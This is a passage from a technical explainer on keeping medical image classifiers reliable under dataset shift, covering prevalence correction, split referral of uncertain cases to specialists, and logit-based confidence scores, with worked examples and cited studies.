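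The number of unlabelled cases mattered little in these experiments, even when it fell to 100. The quality of the classifier's probabilities mattered more, and networks trained on fewer cases led to somewhat worse estimates. Saerens and colleagues also provide a test for deciding whether to correct. It compares how probable the new data are under the old and the new prevalence, and it was significant in every run in which the class shares had changed and in no others. A camera effect could also make the test significant, because its derivation assumes that only the class shares can change.

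*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on finding early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, notes that common ways of developing models still don't deal adequately with prevalence shift.

### Two explanations for the same outputs

When the average logit rises, recentring subtracts a constant from the logits, on the assumption that the rise is a spurious offset, while prior correction with an estimated prevalence adds a constant, on the assumption that positive cases have become more common. Applying the method whose assumption is wrong makes the error worse.

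In the camera example without a change in prevalence, half the patients have the disease, but the confusion-matrix method would estimate 76% and EM about 80% because the logits are displaced. Correcting for 80% would add another 1.4 to logits that are already 1.5 too high. The mean logit for healthy patients would rise to +0.9, and accuracy would fall from 78% to 66%.

A general formula contains both corrections. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, extends the formula of Saerens and colleagues to any kind of shift. For two classes and in log-odds, it becomes:

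correct logit = f + change in the log-odds of disease + log(h₁ / h₀)

h₁ is how many times as common such a case is among diseased patients at the new site as among those in-domain, and h₀ is the same ratio for healthy patients. Under a pure prevalence shift, both ratios are 1 and the last term disappears. When the camera in the example adds 1.5 to every logit, the last term, calculated from the logits, is −1.5. With both changes, the correct logit is f − 2.2 − 1.5, so the most accurate boundary is at f = 3.7.

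Calculating h₁ and h₀ directly would require labels from the new site. Tasche points out that without labels one can't know in advance whether covariate shift or prevalence shift has occurred, so choosing between them requires an extra assumption. He cites a guideline that prior correction suits problems in which the class causes the features. Disease causes the lesions in a retinal photograph, but the camera also affects how they look, so the guideline doesn't settle which shift to assume when a hospital's patients and equipment have both changed.

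A histogram of the logits can sometimes distinguish a camera effect, which moves the healthy and diseased humps sideways, from a prevalence shift, which changes their relative heights. This works only if the two humps are visible. In the example, they merge into one when the classes are equally common, because the class means are only two standard deviations apart.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, look for the cause in the images as well as in the outputs. They use a second network, trained without diagnostic labels, to turn each image into a list of features. Their procedure is as follows:

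1. Test whether the model's outputs or the image features differ between the reference data and the new data.
2. If they do, estimate the new prevalence from the outputs.
3. Resample the reference data to match that prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to prevalence.
5. If it remains, covariate shift is present. If the outputs differed before the resampling and agree after it, prevalence has changed too.

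They report that this separated prevalence shifts, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, including APTOS. With 250 mammography examinations, tests on the outputs detected only 25% of the scanner changes, while tests on features from every network except an untrained one detected at least 80%. A hospital can use tests on features to detect that its images have changed even when the mean logit does not reflect the change.

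The second step is a weak point because the prevalence estimate assumes that only prevalence has changed, which is false in a mixed shift. In the example with both changes, EM would estimate a prevalence of 44% when the true figure is 10%. Taking the prevalence from an independent source, such as a screening register or a small labelled sample, avoids this assumption.

### Using a known positive rate

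If the hospital knows its prevalence, it can separate the camera effect from the change in patients. By reweighting the labelled in-domain cases to 10% prevalence, it can compute the mean logit expected from the old camera, which is −1.6. The observed mean with both changes is −0.1, so the camera raised the mean by 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 restores the original logits, and the hospital can then apply prior correction.

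Another method uses quantiles instead of means. The simplest version sets the boundary so that the share of patients above it equals the prevalence. With 10% prevalence, this is the 90th percentile of the unlabelled logits. This makes false positives and false negatives equal in number, which may not suit a screening programme.

The hospital can instead keep the in-domain error rates. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a pure prevalence shift leaves the true-positive and false-positive rates as they were, while the share of positive predictions changes in a straight line with prevalence:

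share predicted positive = π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

At 10% prevalence, the share of logits above the boundary should be 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.9 × 0.159, or 23%. When both the prevalence and the camera change, setting the boundary so that 23% of the new logits lie above it puts it at 1.5, which exactly matches the camera effect. Unlike recentring, this quantile rule also works if the camera stretches the logits, provided the camera affects both classes alike and keeps the patients in the same order.

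The result depends only moderately on the assumed prevalence. If the hospital assumed 10% and the true prevalence was 5%, the boundary would be about 0.3 too low. Asiaee and Aryan, who study fairness between demographic groups, estimate prevalence separately for each group. Doing the same makes sense here if the disease has become more common in only one group.

### Matching the whole output distribution

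Recentring matches only the mean, whereas *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that matches the whole distribution, called unsupervised prediction alignment. It requires unlabelled predictions from the new scanner and a reference set from the old one. The method replaces each new prediction with the reference prediction at the same percentile. For example, if the 95th percentile is 0.8 on the new scanner and 0.6 on the old one, an output of 0.8 becomes 0.6. The method interpolates linearly between observed values.

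Alignment can undo a change of scale, which adding a constant can't. If the new scanner doubled all the logits above the boundary and left the others unchanged, alignment would shrink the doubled logits back. It would also change the referral order, because the band around the boundary would no longer be symmetric on the original logits. Like recentring, alignment doesn't change AUROC without referral.

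Roschewitz and colleagues trained a breast-cancer network on British mammograms and set its threshold on one scanner so that sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it detects) equalled specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). They then applied it to images from three scanners made by other manufacturers. AUROC held up on all three, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. Alignment largely restored the balance, and on a scanner in Hungary it raised sensitivity plus specificity minus one from 0.295 to 0.651. This sum hardly changed on the other two scanners, or on tissue images from two hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection, because sensitivity and specificity can become unbalanced without their sum falling much.

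Alignment also reduced calibration error on the shifted data from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 measured on the original scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this an advantage over moving the threshold alone, particularly where a clinic uses the size of the output to decide which cases need human review. They measured sensitivity and specificity but did not draw referral curves.

The method needed about 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner, with four images each, to restore the balance, and results were stable with 500 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. In a simulated software update that made the images sharper, refitting the alignment on the previous two weeks of cases quickly restored the balance. The method requires a separate fit for each scanner, and the same should apply to recentring. If half of a hospital's images came from the new camera in the example, subtracting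 0.75 from every logit would leave the new camera's logits too high and make the others too low.

Alignment shares recentring's main assumption. Roschewitz and colleagues state that prevalence must be roughly the same in the reference and new sets, as it was in their breast screening data, where 2.5% of the reference images and 1.8–1.9% of the new ones were positive. If prevalence differs and the hospital knows the new value, they advise resampling the reference set to match. If the cause of the shift is unclear, they advise against automatic correction without further investigation, and suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that staff can look for other causes.

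Alignment does slightly worse than recentring when only prevalence changes. In the example with 10% prevalence and the old camera, alignment would make the model classify half of the patients as diseased, as it did in-domain. Alignment also responds to a new scanner, as it was designed to, so a large adjustment shows that the outputs have changed without identifying the cause. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a later survey, nevertheless presents alignment as a detector of prevalence shift and criticises it for detecting nothing else.

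### Tuning the boundary on labelled cases

With labelled cases from the new site, the developer doesn't need to choose between these explanations. The developer can try each possible boundary on those cases and keep the one with the fewest errors, or the smallest weighted total of errors if missed disease counts for more than a false alarm. A smoother method is to fit a logistic regression of the true diagnosis on the logit and put the boundary where the fitted probability is one half. The labelled cases should be a random sample, as they should be for the referral curve.

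In the example with both changes, a developer with 200 labelled cases could estimate the most accurate boundary with a standard error of about 0.3, provided that they estimate only the constant. The mean of 200 unlabelled logits has a standard error of about 0.2, so labels do not improve precision. They do remove the bias of recentring, which would put the boundary near −0.1 however many images the hospital collected.

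The table compares the methods in this example, where the camera adds 1.5 to the logits and prevalence is 10%. Boundaries are on the scale of the network's original logits, and the percentages are for a model that refers nobody.

| Method | Data from the new site | Boundary | Diseased detected | Healthy cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 0 | 96% | 60% |
| Recentring | Unlabelled images | −0.1 | 96% | 58% |
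| Output-distribution alignment | Unlabelled images | −0.2 | 97% | 55% |
| Prior correction, prevalence from EM | Unlabelled images | 0.2 | 95% | 65% |
| Prior correction, known prevalence | Prevalence | 2.2 | 74% | 91% |
| Quantile that keeps the in-domain error rates | Unlabelled images and prevalence | 1.5 | 84% | 84% |
| Quantile equal to the prevalence | Unlabelled images and prevalence | 2.9 | 61% | 96% |
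| Boundary tuned for accuracy | Labelled images | 3.7 | 46% | 98% |

The methods that use only unlabelled images do little about the camera effect. The other methods differ mainly in how they weigh missed disease against false alarms. A hospital that has labelled a random sample to draw a referral curve can use the same sample for the method in the last row, but it should tune the boundary on one part of the sample and draw the curve on the other.

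The public datasets also violate recentring's assumption. In the chest X-ray data of Srivastava and colleagues, prevalence fell much as in the example, so recentring would push healthy patients' logits up towards or across the boundary. In the retinal data, prevalence rose by 22 percentage points. With class means 4 apart, as in the example, recentring would subtract 0.9 too much from every logit, which would reduce false positives but miss more disease. Subtracting a constant also could not correct the long tail of confident false positives on APTOS without misclassifying many diseased photographs.

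## Referring cases separately within each predicted class

Recentring goes wrong when prevalence changes, because it moves the decision boundary on the strength of the mean logit. Split referral keeps the boundary at zero and leaves every diagnosis as it was. It changes only which patients go to a specialist. To refer a share r of the cases:

1. Run the model on a batch of unlabelled images from the new site.
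2. Divide the images into those the model predicts to be healthy (f < 0) and those it predicts to be diseased (f ≥ 0).
3. Rank each group by predictive entropy, separately from the other.
4. Refer the share r with the highest entropy from each group.

In terms of logits, the referral band runs from −L₀ to L₁, whereas ordinary referral uses the same L on both sides. The developer chooses L₀ so that a share r of the predicted-healthy cases fall inside the band, and L₁ so that a share r of the predicted-diseased cases do. In the earlier example of a camera that adds 1.5 to every logit, the band for referring half the cases runs from −2.3 to 2.3 under ordinary referral and from −1.5 to 2.8 under split referral. Split referral moves the band in the same direction as recentring would, but less far.

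The method needs no labels and no retraining. The predicted probabilities stay the same, and so does the calibration error.

### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a model predicts that 50 patients are healthy and 50 are diseased. Suppose also that every predicted-diseased case has a logit further from zero than any predicted-healthy case.

| Group | Cases | Correct predictions | Patients with the disease |
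|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted healthy, surer | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Predicted healthy, less sure | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Predicted diseased, less sure | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Predicted diseased, surer | 25 | 20 | 20 |

Without referral, accuracy is 80%. Referring half the cases by entropy removes all 50 predicted-healthy cases, since their logits are closest to zero, and accuracy on the other 50 falls to 70%. Split referral keeps the 25 cases with the most confident predictions in each predicted class. Of these, 24 and 20 are classified correctly, so accuracy rises to 88%.

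Five of the 25 predicted-diseased cases that split referral keeps are still confident false positives, meaning healthy patients. The retinal data had the same problem, with a long tail of healthy photographs that had high logits. Accuracy rises because the model also keeps its reliable healthy diagnoses instead of referring them, as ordinary referral did.

Keeping only the 50 predicted-healthy cases would give a higher accuracy (90%) than split referral here, because even the less confident healthy predictions are right more often than the more confident disease predictions. This would send every patient with suspected disease to a doctor, which many screening programmes do anyway.

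### Why accuracy rises with referral

Srivastava and colleagues prove that split referral always raises accuracy if the calibration curve rises monotonically, meaning that patients with a higher predicted probability of disease do have the disease more often. Let K₀ and K₁ be the shares of cases that the model predicts to be healthy and diseased, and let c be the coverage. P₀(c) and P₁(c) are the precisions, the shares of correct predictions among the retained cases of each predicted class. The argument runs as follows:

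1. Split referral retains a share cK₀ of all cases as healthy predictions and cK₁ as predictions of disease.
2. Raising the coverage adds cases to each group, and all of them are less confident than the cases already there.
3. Because the calibration curve is monotonic, each added case is less likely to be right than the least confident case already in its group, and so less likely than the group's average. Both precisions therefore fall as coverage grows.
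4. Accuracy is the average of the two precisions, weighted by the size of each group:

accuracy(c) = [cK₀P₀(c) + cK₁P₁(c)] / [cK₀ + cK₁] = K₀P₀(c) + K₁P₁(c)

Coverage cancels, so the weights are fixed. Accuracy is then a weighted average of two quantities that both fall as coverage grows, so it rises as the model refers more cases.

Ordinary referral also removes the least confident cases from each predicted class, so under the same condition it can't lower either class's precision. But it can lower overall accuracy by changing each class's share of the retained cases. In the example, entropy referral first removes the less confident healthy predictions, which raises the precision of the healthy group from 90% to 96% and leaves that of the diseased group at 70%. Accuracy still falls from 80% to 79%, because the diseased group now makes up two thirds of the retained cases instead of half.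 Once the remaining healthy predictions are also removed, accuracy falls to 70%.

The proof does not depend on the size of the calibration error. It still holds if only 70% of patients with an output of 0.99 have the disease, as long as patients with lower outputs have it less often.

### What the proof leaves open

Rising accuracy doesn't make split referral better than the ordinary rule. The table compares the two rules on the earlier example with normally distributed logits. The calibration curve is monotonic in every row, so the proof applies throughout.

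| New site | Accuracy, no referral | Ordinary referral of 50% | Split referral of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Camera adds 1.5 | 78% | 92% | 95% |
| 10% prevalence | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| Both | 63% | 72% | 71% |

Split referral recovers most of the accuracy lost because of the camera. When the disease becomes rare, it does worse than ordinary referral, although it loses much less than recentring, whose accuracy fell to 69%. At 10% prevalence, most predictions of disease are wrong. Ordinary referral keeps only 29% of all disease predictions, whereas split referral has to keep half, and 43% of those it keeps are errors. Split referral also offers little benefit where ordinary referral already works. Srivastava and colleagues found it very slightly worse than the ordinary rule on in-domain retinal photographs.

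The proof covers accuracy only, but one further step extends it to balanced accuracy. Among the retained cases, the share of diseased patients whom the model detects is

K₁P₁ / [K₁P₁ + K₀(1 − P₀)]

This rises when either precision rises, and so does the corresponding value for healthy patients. In the 100-case example, split referral raises detection of diseased patients from 88% to 95% and clearance of healthy ones from 75% to 83%. These rates should be reported with the precisions of 96% and 80%, because the two breakdowns differ. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) recommends reporting accuracy on the answered cases by both predicted class and true class.

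AUROC has no such guarantee. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients are healthy, all correctly, and that another 100 are diseased, of whom only 20 are. Of these 20, 15 are among the 50 more confident disease predictions and five are among the 50 less confident ones. If the logits carry no further information within each group, AUROC is 0.85. Referring the less confident half of each predicted class raises accuracy from 60% to 65% but lowers AUROC to 0.79. The five diseased and 45 healthy patients in the less confident disease group were mostly ranked correctly against everyone else, and removing them leaves a harder comparison. Only 10% of the patients in this example have the disease, so in low-prevalence screening AUROC may fall as more cases are referred, even when split referral works as proved.

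The guarantee no longer holds if the calibration curve decreases at any point. For example, an image artefact that produces very high logits in healthy patients would make the most confident predictions of disease less reliable than the moderately confident ones. Referral would then remove the more reliable predictions first. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that severe shifts could produce such curves, but leave them to future work.

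A nearly flat curve is also a problem, because referral then raises accuracy only slightly. For the classifier that Mardhani moved from APTOS to DDR, missed cases made up 41% of all healthy predictions and only 46% of those that entropy referral removed. Split referral would remove about 303 healthy predictions instead of 213, but even if 46% of them were missed cases too, about 480 missed cases would remain, hardly fewer than under random referral.

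The proof uses the true frequency of disease at each predicted probability, which a hospital can only estimate, and small samples make this harder. In the 100-case example, the surer predictions of disease are right 80% of the time and the less sure ones 60%. If those were the true rates, the less sure predictions would still be right more often in about 4% of samples with 25 cases in each group. Accuracy on a finite batch can also fall by chance as the hospital refers cases.

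The curve for a subgroup can also fall even when the curve for all patients is monotonic. Jones and colleagues derive conditions on the distribution of confidence under which abstention helps, and these can hold for one group of patients but fail for another. If a model confidently classifies patients with untreated pleural effusion as healthy, referring an equal share of each predicted class would not send them to a specialist, because they would still be among the most confident healthy predictions.

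### When cases arrive one at a time

The published version of split referral ranks cases within a test batch, so whether a patient is referred to a specialist depends partly on who else is in the batch, and nobody can be referred until the batch is complete. To decide on each image as it arrives, a clinic can compute L₀ and L₁ once, store them, and refer a new case if its logit lies between −L₀ and L₁.

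The rarer predicted class determines how many unlabelled images this takes. In the example with 10% prevalence and the old camera, a batch of 200 images would contain about 45 predictions of disease. If the target is to refer half of each predicted class, the share of disease predictions actually referred would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the healthy predictions. Reducing the standard error for disease predictions to 3 points would take a batch of about 1,200 images.

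Stored cutoffs can also become outdated. Suppose the clinic sets them on the old camera with equal prevalence, which gives −2.1 and 2.1, and then installs the camera that adds 1.5. The rule now refers 66% of healthy predictions and 37% of disease predictions. Because its band is symmetric around zero, the rule now works the same way as ordinary referral, and accuracy on the retained cases is 91% instead of the 95% that new cutoffs would give. Someone monitoring only the total referral rate would probably not notice, because it is 47%, close to the intended 50%. Monitoring the rate separately for each predicted class would reveal the change, and the clinic could then recompute the cutoffs from recent images.

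Breast screening studies already use stored cutoffs. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists one 2023 study that used a score chosen in advance to rule out about half of the examinations, and another that used a cutoff from an external development set.

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Referring equal shares from each predicted class gives false alarms and missed diseases equal weight. The next table shows what is left of the earlier 100 cases after referring 50 of them in each of three ways. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors when a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed disease counts as 1, 5 or 20.

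| Cases the model keeps | Accuracy | Missed disease | False alarms | Cost, miss = 1 | Cost, miss = 5 | Cost, miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predicted diseased (ordinary referral) | 70% | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Surer half of each (split referral) | 88% | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| All predicted healthy | 90% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 |

Split referral is the best of the three if a missed disease is considered between 1.25 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 10, the ordinary rule is best despite its poor accuracy, because it happens to send specialists every patient the model would have cleared.

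If the model's probabilities were accurate, the costs alone would determine the referral rule. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the decision threshold for a calibrated model that answers every case. When correct answers cost nothing, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both error costs. If a missed disease costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is a 10% chance of disease, so the decision is most uncertain at 10% rather than 50%. If a referral costs 0.45, the model should clear a patient only when the probability of disease is below 0.45/9, or 5%, diagnose disease only when it is above 1 − 0.45/1, or 55%, and refer patients in between. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points that also include the specialist's error rate,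 since a referral is worth less if the specialist may also be wrong.

On shifted data the probabilities are usually wrong, so a developer who wants unequal shares needs labelled cases to choose those shares. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* describes a search that could choose them. It starts with no rejections and repeatedly raises whichever class's cutoff gains the most accuracy per additional rejection, until it reaches the permitted rejection rate. On the 100 cases, it would first refer the less sure predictions of disease and then the surer ones, reaching the 90% solution. A developer could use total cost instead of accuracy.

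For any rejection rate, the best set of class-specific cutoffs is at least as accurate as a single cutoff, because the cutoffs can all be equal. The size of the gain is less certain. When classifying five kinds of farmland from optical and radar images, the search beat Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20%, but the cutoffs were tuned on the same test data used to measure the gain. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, set per-class cutoffs on validation data instead. On ImageNet photographs, this raised accuracy on the retained images by 0.4% and coverage by 1.3% compared with a single cutoff.

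A developer with no labels can still decide on clinical grounds to refer, say, 60% of the healthy predictions and 20% of the disease predictions. The model then keeps 40% of the healthy predictions and 80% of the disease predictions. The proof carries over in part, because if the first share stays at half the second as the model refers more cases, the weights are again fixed and accuracy rises.

In breast screening, the shares are very unequal. In the design that *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulates, the AI clears examinations that it confidently rates as normal, and a radiologist reads all the suspicious and uncertain ones. When the AI is confident of cancer, a warning protects against oversights. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 56.7% of 461,818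 examinations as normal and triggered the warning for only 1.5%. In the group whose radiologists used the AI, accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those radiologists also sent 8,032 of the examinations tagged as normal to further discussion, and found 20 cancers among them.

Where every positive result leads to an appointment, lowering the decision threshold is a simpler alternative to referral. Mardhani tried both on 366 APTOS photographs, without a domain shift. Lowering the threshold until the classifier missed no disease produced 67 false alarms. Referring 73 uncertain cases also left no disease missed, with only 14 false alarms among the rest. But if a specialist sees every positive or referred patient, the workload is nearly the same, at 221 patients with the lower threshold and 216 with referral.

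### Uncertainty about the disease itself

Instead of choosing unequal shares, one can rank cases by how unsure the model is about the dangerous classes in particular. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, published in February 2026, propose such a score for models that make several predictions per image, such as ensembles and networks with dropout. If μ_k is the mean predicted probability of class k and σ_k² is its variance across the predictions, the score is

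C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

The sum of these scores over the classes approximates the mutual information, or epistemic uncertainty. The formula comes from a second-order Taylor expansion of the entropy around the mean prediction, and the entropy's curvature gives the division by μ_k. Variance alone is a poor guide for rare classes because it can't exceed μ_k(1 − μ_k). With a mean probability of 0.01, the variance stays below 0.01 even if individual predictions jump between 0 and 1, but C_k can still come close to one half.

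With two classes, ranking cases by C_k for disease treats the predicted classes differently, unlike referring an equal share of each. Suppose two patients have mean predicted probabilities of disease of 0.1 and 0.9, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the predictions. Their scores for disease are 0.05 and 0.006. Entropy would rank them equally, but C_k gives priority for referral to the first patient, whom the model would otherwise have cleared.

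Toure and Stephens tested the score on 39,970 retinal photographs from EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2, using a variational network and 30 predictions per image. They merged the five grades into four and treated the highest two as critical. They measured the critical false-negative rate, the share of retained critical cases that the model classifies as non-critical.

| Ranking score | Rate at 80% coverage | Average over all coverages |
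|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.401 | 0.604 |
| Mutual information | 0.339 | 0.436 |
| Larger variance of the two critical grades | 0.379 | 0.606 |
| Larger C_k of the two critical grades | 0.302 | 0.285 |

With entropy, the average miss rate is so far above the rate at 80% coverage that it must have risen as the model referred more cases. The model referred the critical cases it was uncertain about and kept the ones it had missed with high confidence. C_k prevented this, although at 80% coverage the model still missed 30% of the critical cases it kept. Mutual information could not distinguish dangerous errors from mild ones. It averaged 0.024 nats for photographs of the most severe grade that the model classified as healthy, and 0.027 for those it placed just one grade too low.

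The best score depended on how the network produced its predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, C_k averaged 0.419, almost the same as mutual information at 0.425. Another score from Toure and Stephens did far better, averaging 0.197. It is high only when both a critical and a non-critical grade are uncertain and probability moves from one to the other between predictions. This score also ranked first with an ensemble of five networks. Toure and Stephens attribute the change in ranking under dropout to skewed predictions for rare grades, which make the Taylor approximation inaccurate. They provide a check that compares the next term of the expansion with C_k. By this check, the approximation was reliable for only 63% of photographs of the most severe grade, even with the variational network.

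None of this tests domain shift, because the three collections were pooled before the photographs were split into training and test sets. The score is also no use to a developer with a single ordinary network, because it would be zero for every patient.

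## Replacing the confidence score when there are many classes

With a single two-class network, a developer gains nothing by replacing the top probability with the margin or the entropy, because all three rank patients by the distance of one logit from zero. A network with many classes has many logits, and different functions of them can rank the same cases differently. The developer can therefore change which cases are referred by choosing a different confidence score after training.

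### Four scores computed from the logits

Let z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ z_C be the logits for one image, sorted from largest to smallest, and let μ be their mean. Cattelan and Silva compared more than 20 scores that need only these numbers. The main ones are:

maximum logit = z₁

logit margin = z₁ − z₂

top probability at temperature T = exp(z₁/T) / Σ exp(z_k/T)

centred p-norm score = (z₁ − μ) / (Σ |z_k − μ|^p)^(1/p)

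The maximum logit is a flawed confidence score because it depends on the general level of an image's logits. Training does not fix this level, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The p-norm score removes the level by subtracting the mean from each logit, then divides the largest result by the p-norm of all the results. A higher p gives the large logits more influence on the norm.

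Temperature scaling normally picks the T that makes the correct labels most probable. For selection, Cattelan and Silva instead pick the T that gives the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve on labelled held-out images, and they choose p the same way.

A made-up example with 1,000 classes shows how far the scores can disagree. Image A has one logit of 7 and 999 logits of 0. Image B has one logit of 7, one of 6 and 998 of −5.

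| Score | Image A | Image B | Referred first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 52% | 73% | A |
| Predictive entropy | 4.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Maximum logit | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Logit margin | 7 | 1 | B |
| Top probability at T = 0.5 | 99.9% | 88% | B |
| Centred p-norm, p = 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | B |

For image A, the network spreads a 48% probability thinly over 999 classes. If that 48% is accurate, A is the riskier image and Chow's rule is right to refer it first. If it is an artefact of training, B is riskier because it has a plausible second class. The other scores can therefore improve on the top probability only when errors in the predicted probabilities rank the images in the wrong order of risk.

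### What Cattelan and Silva found on ImageNet

They tested 84 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing in each of ten random splits. They measured a normalised area under the risk-coverage curve, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

The scores brought clear gains for 58 of the 84 classifiers and none for the other 26. The table gives results for one network from each group.

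| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Top probability, T tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Top probability, T tuned for selection | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Centred p-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet-V2-XL is accurate, but its top probability predicted its errors poorly even on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Referring more images by this score never brought the error rate on the rest below 5%, and at low coverage it raised the error rate. With a tuned score, the same network could answer 55.3% of images with an error rate of 2%. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no other score did better than the top probability, and the logit margin and p-norm score did slightly worse.

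Because of cases like VGG16, Cattelan and Silva use the top probability whenever a new score does not clearly beat it on labelled data. With this fallback, the normalised area fell by an average of 0.069 for the p-norm score, 0.058 for the temperature tuned for selection, 0.055 for the logit margin and 0.037 for the usual calibration temperature.

Using p = 5 for every network gave an average gain of 0.068, almost as much as tuning p for each one, although p = 2 gave only 0.015. The labels are therefore needed mainly to decide whether to switch scores. With 500 tuning images instead of 5,000, the average gain from the p-norm score was still 0.067, while the gain from tuning the temperature dropped to 0.052.

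### Why the top probability fails

Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that improved most with a new score were underconfident, while networks with very high top probabilities tended to rank their errors well. They had first suspected overconfidence, which is common in modern networks. They now suspect training techniques that replace a definite label with a softer one. For example, label smoothing trains the network to leave a little probability on every wrong class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels.

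As image A shows, tiny probabilities on each of 999 classes add up to a large one. This total can vary between images for reasons unrelated to the risk of error. In an EfficientNet-B3 network, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the weight of the second-ranked class in the top probability. Their combined weight was 0.005 times that of the second-ranked class with the tuned temperature, and 0.024 times with the p-norm score.

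The successful scores all reduce the influence of these unlikely classes. The logit margin uses only the two largest logits. A temperature below 1 has nearly the same effect, because dividing the logits by it widens the gaps between them. This explains why the same networks tend to benefit from all three methods.

Repairing the score also makes it easier to choose a network. Before tuning, some of the more accurate networks were worse at selection than less accurate ones. After tuning, the networks' ranking by area under the risk-coverage curve depended almost entirely on their accuracy, so a developer could start with the most accurate one.

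### Does the gain survive a shift?

To test this, Cattelan and Silva tuned the scores on clean ImageNet photographs and applied them unchanged to two shifted datasets. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

On ImageNetV2, the gains for the 84 networks were similar to those on clean photographs. For a ResNet-50, Cattelan and Silva also measured how many images it could answer while keeping its clean accuracy of 80.8%:

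| Test images | Accuracy, no referral | Coverage, top probability | Coverage, tuned temperature | Coverage, centred p-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |

The p-norm score increased the number of moderately corrupted photographs the network could answer from 523 to 586 out of 1,000, at the same accuracy. These are the best coverages possible on the test images, and finding the right cutoff in practice is a separate problem.

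The shift still made the ranking worse for every network, by about as much as the network's loss of accuracy would predict. The new score corrected a fault that the network already had on clean photographs and kept on shifted ones. In the retinal case, by contrast, referral worked on the American photographs and failed only on the Indian ones.

### Why this cannot repair a two-class model

The p-norm score is useless with two classes, as the formula shows. Let d be the difference between the larger and the smaller logit:

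1. The mean lies halfway between them, so the centred logits are d/2 and −d/2.
2. Their p-norm is (2 × (d/2)^p)^(1/p) = 2^(1/p) × d/2.
3. Dividing the larger centred logit by this norm gives (d/2) / (2^(1/p) × d/2) = 2^(−1/p).

The difference d cancels, so with p = 2 every patient gets a score of 0.71 and the order of referral is arbitrary. The fallback would detect this and return to the top probability.

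The other scores do not solve this problem. The logit margin and a tuned temperature leave the order of two-class cases unchanged, so the confident false positives on APTOS would still be referred last. The maximum logit equals μ + d/2, where μ is the mean of the two logits and d is the gap between them. It can change the order in a network with two separate outputs, but only through μ, which does not indicate which class is more likely.

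The same applies to chest X-ray models that produce a separate logit for each disease. They may cover a dozen diseases, but each diagnosis is a two-class decision.

### The case for margins

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, recommend the logit margin because it does not depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number λ changes none of the predicted classes, but it can change how the top probability ranks the cases. With g_k = z₁ − z_k as the gap between the top class and class k,

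top probability = 1 / Σ exp(−λ g_k)

If λ is very large, only the smallest gap matters, and the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. If λ is close to zero, all gaps count equally, and the ranking approaches that of z₁ − μ. Liang and colleagues object that rescaling the logits is enough to make a softmax score look better or worse, and that no scale between these extremes is the natural one.

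They illustrate this with four classes of points in a plane, centred at the corners of a square. The best classifier for these data is linear, and they multiplied its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The risk-coverage curve of the top probability changed each time. At small scales, the top probability mostly referred points near the middle of the square, where all four classes meet. The margin referred points along the boundaries between classes, including those far from the middle.

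However, this example has a correct scale. The points in each class have a variance of 0.15 in each direction, so multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, gives the true probabilities. All four scales were too small, so the classifier was underconfident each time, the same fault that Cattelan and Silva found in real networks. The top probability would be the best score at the correct scale, but finding that scale requires labelled data, which the margin does not require.

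Liang and colleagues also expect margins to work under moderate shifts, because a case that a small shift pushes into the wrong class usually lands close to the boundary. The margin still did best when they moved the points at random by up to 0.5 in each direction. Moving them by up to 2 mixed the classes thoroughly, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage.

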